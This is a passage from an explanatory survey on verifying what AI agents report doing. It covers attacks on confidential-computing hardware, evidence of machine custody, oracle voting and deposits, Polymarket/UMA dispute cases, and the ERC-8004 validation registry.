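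The parts for the DDRop attack cost $159 per board, not counting labour or research. The attacker needs physical access to the machine once and must already control its main software. On Intel TDX, the attacker can start a virtual machine with any code and replace its recorded measurement with that of a trusted program. Genuine Intel hardware then signs the false measurement. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop was the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

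DDRop weakens the argument that a data centre provides enough protection. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that a technician, a contractor or someone in the supply chain could install the board, and that a government could compel access. An employee would need only one visit, because the rest of the attack runs in software.

Other attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor (the software that runs a server's virtual machines) can interfere with the start-up of SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX. The hypervisor can then read or change the protected machines' memory or forge valid attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the root seed used to derive the attestation key.

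Makers can often fix software flaws with updates, and relying parties can then refuse attestations from machines that haven't installed the updates. But an update cannot make a stolen seed secret again. Flashbots' defence does not cover these attacks if the attacker is the cloud company or has taken over its hypervisor.

### Leaked secrets and forged readings

Many attacks on enclaves reveal data without letting the attacker forge anything. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes an example that concerns AI directly. A protected virtual machine shares its processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, with the host, so a malicious host can watch which parts of memory the virtual machine uses and work out what it is doing without decrypting anything.

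The researchers used this to reconstruct prompts sent to language models. Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer looks up each piece of it in a table, and the pattern of lookups reveals the words. The tokenizer runs on the main processor, so protecting the graphics processor that runs the model doesn't stop the attack. The attack worked on all three Intel server processors tested, and Intel's threat model excludes it.

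If an agent's prompt contained the company's invoices and bank login, the host could use TDXRay's prompt attack to see them, but not to change a reading or sign a false one. Hornetz and colleagues also built a tokenizer whose memory use looks the same for any text, and found the slowdown acceptable.

The distinction no longer holds when the leaked secret is a key. In a standard test, TDXRay recovered an encryption key from software known to be vulnerable to this type of attack. *SKYFALL*, a software attack on AMD processors, can extract data from protected virtual machines. If such an attack revealed an oracle's signing key, the attacker could forge readings from then on, and the attestation for the key would still be genuine. The code that uses the key therefore needs much stronger protection against leaks than code that handles public prices.

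A secret can also reach the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into connections that combine TLS with attestation. An attacker can show the client an attestation from a genuine enclave while diverting the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

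A valid attestation is therefore not quite enough reason for the company to send its bank login to an enclave. Even if the enclave is genuine, somebody else may receive the password.

### Evidence of who holds the machine

An attestation does not cover who has custody of a machine, so several projects are adding separate evidence of custody. Intel's is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines the format. Either the owner, a cloud company or another manager of the machines signs the endorsement, rather than Intel.

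Each Intel machine has an identifier that appears in its attestations, and an endorsement links that identifier to the owner's name. A verifier compares the identifier in the attestation with the one in the endorsement and reports the owner's name if they match. An attacker who extracted a key from a server in a garage could still produce a valid attestation, but it would carry the identifier of a machine that no cloud company would have endorsed.

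Bronk and colleagues do not let the result of verification depend on the owner's name, so the verifier's success message is easy to misread. They state that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer, who may be someone other than the owner. The garage's owner could issue a valid endorsement naming the garage, so the relying party has to decide which owners and signers to accept.

The endorsement also contains no claim about guards, locks or inspections. The relying party has to infer from the name "csp.example" that the machine is in a well-protected building. If an employee of that company installed a DDRop board, the endorsement would still be valid.

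An endorsement can remain valid for years, because Intel's software gives each one a five-year life by default and the format has no way to revoke one individually. An operator can reset a machine to give it a new identifier, which makes all its old endorsements useless. Bronk and colleagues recommend doing this when a machine changes hands.

The software is recent. The first release of Intel's generator could only extract machines' identifiers, according to Benny_Intel's post on Intel's forum, *Platform Ownership Endorsements*. By July 2026, Bronk and colleagues could list open-source programs for creating and checking endorsements. The format is still an Internet-Draft, and the survey identified no equivalent for AMD.

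Some clouds already provide evidence of custody in their own formats. The survey compared them around the middle of 2026:

| Provider | Signed evidence of who holds the machine | Can a smart contract check it? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | Yes, as part of the attestation | Yes |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes, through Microsoft's certificates | Only indirectly |
| Google Cloud, ordinary protected virtual machines | No | There is nothing to check |
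| OVH and OpenMetal | No | There is nothing to check |

According to the survey, a machine in a basement lab running Google's published firmware could produce an attestation that looked just like one from Google's data centre. Google was reportedly working on a way to link attestations to its own machines. Nitro's evidence is the simplest to check, but Nitro does not encrypt memory, so it offers no protection against an Amazon employee with physical access.

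Proof of Cloud, an alliance that keeps a register of machines, is meant for cases where the operator can't or won't sign an endorsement. Its members include several of the blockchain projects affected by the attacks. At its first level, human witnesses confirm that a particular provider controls a particular machine. Two further levels would add cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring, but the survey found only the first in operation. Outsiders could not yet query the register, and smart contracts could not use it. Sending people to check each processor would also be hard on a large scale.

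A simpler option is an allowlist of individual processors known to be in secure places. This would block a key stolen from any other machine. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing allowlists or location checks. Whoever maintains the list can let in a bad machine or shut out a competitor. Secret Network admits machines on Azure automatically and requires an allowlist or a vote for the rest.

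Each of these methods requires the relying party to trust someone else as well, whether the owner who signs, the witness who visits, or the keeper of the list. That can still be worthwhile. A bookkeeper may have no opinion on a small oracle company but reasonably believe that Microsoft would not let its staff tamper with servers over a $142 invoice. That belief is harder to justify when the oracle controls a billion dollars.

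Open hardware projects aim to reduce the number of parties that users must trust. The Trustless TEE Initiative, which Flashbots launched, supports research on chips with public designs that would withstand physical attacks. In one project, the chip would regenerate its signing key from tiny variations in its silicon instead of storing the key. Probing the chip would tend to destroy those variations. Another project would let people inspect a finished chip without damaging it, though buyers who did not inspect their own chips would still have to trust someone else's inspection. The signing chip alone is a four-year programme, and the survey describes the full system as years away. Flashbots also mentions a project called spaceTEE, which would run the hardware in satellites to keep attackers away from it.

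Intel is retiring SGX, the technology that Town Crier used. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, the company announced in October 2026 that its Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last to support SGX. Intel will support existing machines into the early 2030s and focus on TDX. Oracles built on SGX will eventually have to move to another technology, but TDX on current servers has the same weakness in its memory encryption.

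### If a signature scheme fails

All these methods, including the custody endorsements, depend on digital signatures. A thief who extracts one server's key can forge attestations until somebody revokes the key. An attacker who broke the signature scheme itself could forge Intel's root signature and certify machines that don't exist, without access to any server. The attacker could also forge web certificates and signed receipts that used the same scheme.

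In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026), the two companies reported that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so it is unclear whether attestations are affected.

Hardware makers are preparing for quantum computers, which could break many current signature schemes. In August 2026, the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM security chip, issued guidance on when a maker may call a TPM ready for post-quantum cryptography. Buyers can use the guidance to check a maker's claims before buying, according to Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* (2026). Intel also plans to add post-quantum cryptography as it shifts from SGX to TDX.

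The chips have to be replaced, and so does every signature in the chain. Version 1.0 of Intel's endorsement format allows only ES384, an elliptic-curve scheme that a large quantum computer could break. An endorsement that a cloud company signed in 2026 with the default lifetime would be valid until 2031. Switching schemes sooner would require Intel to revise the format and the cloud company to sign a new endorsement for every machine.

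## Several oracles, voting and deposits

A contract's author can ask several oracles, rather than rely on one server, and act on the answer that most of them give. This voting works if the oracles fail independently. Alternatively, the author can require each oracle to deposit money, which it loses if somebody shows that its answer was false. That works if somebody is likely to notice a false answer.

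### Two tests of voting

Zhang and colleagues, who designed Town Crier, tried two-out-of-three voting with their put option contract, which needs a share price. In one test, a single enclave looked up the price on Bloomberg, Google Finance and Yahoo Finance and took the majority answer. The enclave visited the sites one after another, so this took about 1.7 seconds, the sum of the three lookup times. The contract still received one answer, so the gas cost did not change.

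In the other test, three enclaves read the same website, and the contract counted their votes. Zhang and colleagues put the cost at 35.6 cents, compared with 11.9 cents for a single enclave. The true figure may be a little higher, because three readings alone come to about 35.7 cents and storing the votes until two agree costs another 5.85 cents.

Voting among websites guards against one site with a wrong price, but an attacker who has stolen the enclave's key can sign any price without visiting a site. If several enclaves vote instead, one stolen key is not enough, but three honest enclaves will sign the same wrong price if the website they read is wrong. An author could combine the two by having three enclaves each read three websites. The contract would then get the right price even if one enclave and one website failed at the same time.

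Matching answers are harder to count for live prices, because three honest oracles may read $42.00, $42.01 and $42.03 within the same second. The contract can take the median instead. If one of the three oracles is dishonest, the median still falls within the range of the two honest readings.

### The chance of a wrong majority

Suppose that three oracles answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether invoice 207 has been paid, and that each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

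```
P(wrong majority) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³
```

With p = 2 percent, this is about 0.12 percent, or one-seventeenth of the risk with a single oracle.

The independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose there is also a 0.5 percent chance of a fault that makes all three oracles wrong at once. The chance of a wrong majority is then

```
0.005 + 0.995 × 0.00118 ≈ 0.0062
```

or about 0.62 percent, five times as high. Adding two more oracles of the same kind would reduce it only to 0.51 percent, because no number of votes can outweigh a fault that affects every voter.

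The contract could also require all three oracles to agree. It would then be less likely to accept a false answer, but any one oracle could hold up a payment by going offline or disagreeing.

### What oracles share

Oracles that look separate often have one or more of these in common:

- **The chip maker.** Three enclaves on Intel servers are all exposed to the same hardware attacks. If the contract accepts any attested key, a thief with one stolen attestation key could even register three imaginary oracles and outvote the real ones.
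- **The cloud.** *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a network that anyone may join but whose nodes all run on Google's protected virtual machines in the United States. One company, or one government with power over it, could interfere with every node.
- **The source.** Three oracles that read the Paris airport's temperature sensor would all have signed the same suspicious spike. Different websites may also buy their figures from the same supplier.
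- **The code.** Three enclaves that run the same program will make the same mistakes.

The company with the $142 invoice could reduce the overlap by using an Intel enclave in one cloud, an AMD enclave in another and a TLSNotary notary. The first could read the supplier's portal, the second the company's bank statement and the third the payment company's records. Somebody would then have to review three programs instead of one. The three sources may also disagree while the money is on its way, even if no oracle has failed.

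Voting requires the oracles to report on the same payment. With two-out-of-three voting, an attacker has to break two oracles. In VET, each proof covers a different call, so breaking one proof is enough to falsify the trace.

### Secrets and several operators

Adding operators makes a false answer harder to produce but a shared secret easier to steal. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that if several operators run the same program, a different result from one honest operator is enough to reveal a problem. But if they all hold the same secret, a thief needs to break into only one of them.

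Suppose the company gives its bank login to three enclaves, each with a 2 percent chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 percent. With five enclaves, it is 9.6 percent. Spreading the enclaves across several countries does not solve this, because a government needs access to only one machine to get the login. In the United States, the government can use a national security letter to demand records from a cloud company and forbid the company to tell its customer. The survey counts more than 11,000 such letters in 2023.

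Multi-party computation can split the login so that no operator holds all of it, but it is slower and adds network traffic. An approach with less overhead is to have several oracles read only information they can access without a secret or with a harmless login. The company might let three oracles view the supplier's portal through read-only accounts and give none of them its bank login.

### How large a deposit has to be

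Voting alone does not stop operators from taking bribes. Pasdar, Dong and Lee (2021), in *Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns*, describe systems where participants stake money on an answer, earn a reward if it matches the final outcome and pay a penalty if it does not. They judge such a system by whether an attacker would spend more than they could gain.

For a single oracle, let G be the gain from a false report, D the deposit and q the chance that somebody detects the lie. If the oracle keeps the gain either way, lying is unprofitable on average only if

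```
q × D > G
```

For a gain of $10,000 and a 25 percent chance of detection, the deposit must exceed $40,000. If detection also cancels the gain, for example because the contract has not paid out yet, it only has to exceed $30,000. This is a good reason to delay large payments until others have had time to check the report.

The chance of detection matters as much as the deposit. If the chance of catching a lie about a company's private bank balance were 1 percent, the same $10,000 gain would require a deposit of $1 million. One deposit also cannot safely back many reports, because an oracle that plans to lose the deposit can lie in all of them.

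Voting adds another difficulty because it rewards voters for matching one another's answers. Pasdar and colleagues connect these systems with the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Everyone telling the truth can be an equilibrium, but so can everyone giving the same false answer, because a voter who expects that answer to win does best by voting for it.

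### Propose, challenge and vote

Asking many people to vote on every question would be slow and expensive. An optimistic oracle accepts a proposed answer unless somebody objects, and holds a vote only when there is a dispute. The best-known example is UMA, which settles bets on the prediction market Polymarket. CoinDesk (2025) and the financial company Galaxy describe parts of the process, which goes roughly as follows:

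1. Somebody proposes an answer and posts a bond of about $750.
2. Others have a limited time to challenge it by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands.
3. After a first challenge, somebody proposes an answer again. If that draws a challenge too, the question goes to holders of the UMA token, whose votes count in proportion to their tokens.

Most questions never need a vote, so this is cheap. The bond discourages careless proposals and gives other people a reason to look for mistakes. But the bond is tiny compared with some of the bets. A trader who stands to make $100,000 from a false answer would risk $750 even if a challenge were certain, provided they had a fair chance of winning the vote. The system therefore relies on the voters to stop such a trader.

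Some versions also rely on a particular party to settle the outcome. OpenZeppelin, a security company, audited software that connects Polymarket to a "managed" version of UMA's oracle. When somebody disputes a request, the software can automatically submit one replacement, and an authorised account can submit more within a set budget. The software records the final outcome only when a "trusted resolver" settles the request.

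### A disputed vote on a mineral deal

In March 2025, Polymarket users were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with US President Donald Trump before April. About $7 million was at stake. According to CoinDesk, the market's estimated probability of a "yes" rose from 9 to 100 percent between March 24 and 25, although there was no official agreement.

A Polymarket market on Ukraine resolved to "yes", and somebody challenged the result. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, a large holder of UMA tokens then cast enough "yes" votes to sway the outcome, and the answer stood. Polymarket acknowledged that the market had "resolved against the expectations of our users" but refused to refund the losing side. According to CoinDesk, it also acknowledged that the resolution was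 premature and promised clearer rules.

Concentrated voting power is still a concern. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran was in dispute because the two countries had announced an interim agreement, but the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that nine token holders controlled half of the voting power. With voting power this concentrated, the number of voters is a poor guide to how many people an attacker would have to persuade.

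A lopsided vote can be contentious too. Another market asked whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin, worth about $2.5 million, between May 26 and 31, but did not submit the regulatory filing showing the sale until June 1, according to Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray*. About 98.6 percent of the voting power nevertheless supported "no", as The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reported. Galaxy quotes the clarification that gave the reason: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify."

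The disagreement was about whether the deadline applied to the sale or to the evidence for it, so nobody had to dispute the facts of the sale to reach that result. The same ambiguity could arise if an agent had to pay a supplier by Friday and the money arrived on Friday evening, but the portal didn't show it until Monday. Before the agent starts, the company and the agent's host should agree on which record decides the question, which time counts and how long they will wait for evidence.

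### Disputes over an agent's work

Deposits could support agents that work for strangers. In the *ERC-8004* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum, a developer gives the example of Alice, who wants to pay Bob to run a job, though neither trusts the other. Alice puts the payment in escrow, and they agree beforehand on what will release it. A group of voters could approve the result, a third party they both trust could re-run the job, or Bob could prove that he ran it in an enclave. Or the escrow contract could pay Bob after a set time unless Alice objects, much as an optimistic oracle would.

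If the job is a pure computation, the contract can settle a dispute without relying on anyone's opinion. A developer in the forum's *ERC-8004* discussion describes a system, AgentChain, that works this way. The worker locks up a deposit and submits a result, which anybody may challenge. If someone does, the two sides narrow down their disagreement until a single step of the computation remains. This takes 11 rounds for a computation of 4 billion steps. A proof of that step decides who was right, and the loser forfeits the deposit.

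Truebit, an earlier system for Ethereum, uses a similar procedure. Pasdar and colleagues note that it also pays challengers from a jackpot. If workers were always honest, challengers would never win a deposit, and without the jackpot they might stop checking.

Two parties cannot replay a payment step by step, so a dispute over the $142 would still need an oracle or a vote. Delays are also a problem for actions that nobody can undo. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between agents, gives the example of an agent that buys electricity grid capacity during a spike in demand. Each purchase settles immediately, with no human watching, and nothing can be recovered afterwards. A successful challenge the next day could take somebody's deposit but would not reverse the purchase.

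### The ERC-8004 validation registry

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a proposed Ethereum standard that would give such checks a common place on the blockchain. It sets out three registries: one for agents' identities, one for feedback from their clients, and one for independent validation of their work. Ethereum's standards site lists it as a draft.

The first two registries are in use. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied them on three blockchains from their launch in early 2026 to May 13 and found more than 170,000 registered agents, but no confirmed deployment of the validation registry on any of the three main networks. In the forum's *ERC-8004* discussion, developers mention that others are still revising it.

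In a later version of the proposal, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the registry works through two calls. First, the agent's owner or operator submits a request that names one validator and links to the evidence, usually with a hash of it. The validator then responds with a number from 0 to 100, where 0 can mean the work failed and 100 that it passed. Only the named validator may respond, but it may do so more than once, for example to give a provisional verdict and later a final one.

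The proposal leaves the method of validation open. For the invoice, the options would differ considerably in what they could establish:

- Validators with money at stake could re-run the job. This suits a calculation but not a payment.
- A zero-knowledge proof could cover the model's request but not the payment itself.
- An enclave oracle could attest to the payment company's response, or do a read-back on the supplier's portal.
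- A trusted judge could examine the evidence, or a smart contract could act as the validator and require agreement from, say, three members of a committee of five.

A committee needs such a contract because each request names only one validator. The developers in the forum discussion have drafted an extension that would coordinate several validators directly.

*RAILS* criticises the registry for specifying where a validator records a result but not how the validator obtains it or what standard the result must meet. That flexibility is reasonable for a general interface, but it leaves a score of 100 with no fixed meaning. The agent's operator also chooses the validator, and could choose a friend. The registry can return an average score, so if three friends each give 100 and an independent validator gives 0, the average is 75. A relying party can avoid this by requesting only scores from validators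 it already trusts.

The registry does not hold deposits either. Ethereum's text leaves rewards and penalties to each validation service, so the relying party has to find out separately whether a validator would lose anything by lying.

Xiong and colleagues studied the feedback registry and classified 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 percent on Base as Sybils, meaning accounts that appear to act together while posing as separate reviewers. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. After the researchers removed the suspect reviews, 86.8 percent of the rated agents on Base had no valid feedback left. These figures concern reviews, not validation, but a vote among validators would have the same weakness if anyone could create new validators for a few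 cents.

ERC-8436, a draft added to Ethereum's standards repository in October 2026, describes how groups of agents, people or contracts could vote on a decision and hear appeals, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards*. Its registries would record the decision, and other contracts would act on it.

### Which actions several parties can observe

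Voting is most useful when the voters can observe the action separately. For some tool calls this is easy, and for others only one server knows what happened:

| Action | Who can observe the result | What several oracles add |
|---|---|---|
| Payment on a public blockchain | Anyone who runs a node | Little on the same chain, where nodes already check it; protection against a false report to an outside system |
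| Publishing a web page | Anyone who can open the page | Protection against a dishonest oracle, or a server that shows visitors different pages |
| Bank transfer | The two banks and any payment company involved | Separate records, if their owners allow access |
| Email | The sender's and recipient's mail services | Separate records, if their owners allow access |
| Change to a private database | The database server | Protection against a dishonest oracle, but not a dishonest server |

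To check that the agent has published a new page, the company could have oracles in several countries fetch the page and compare hashes of its text. If the agent had published nothing, its host would have to corrupt most of the oracles to hide this. Before hashing, the oracles would need to remove parts of the page that change with each visit, such as advertisements and the time.

A private database is much harder to check this way. If the agent reports that it updated a customer's address, three oracles that query the database will get the same server's answer three times. If the agent's host runs that server, the host can show all three oracles a row it never saved, and they will agree. Deposits add little, because outsiders cannot see the row and so have no basis for a challenge. The company would gain more from running the database itself, or from having a party independent of the host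 keep a copy of each change.
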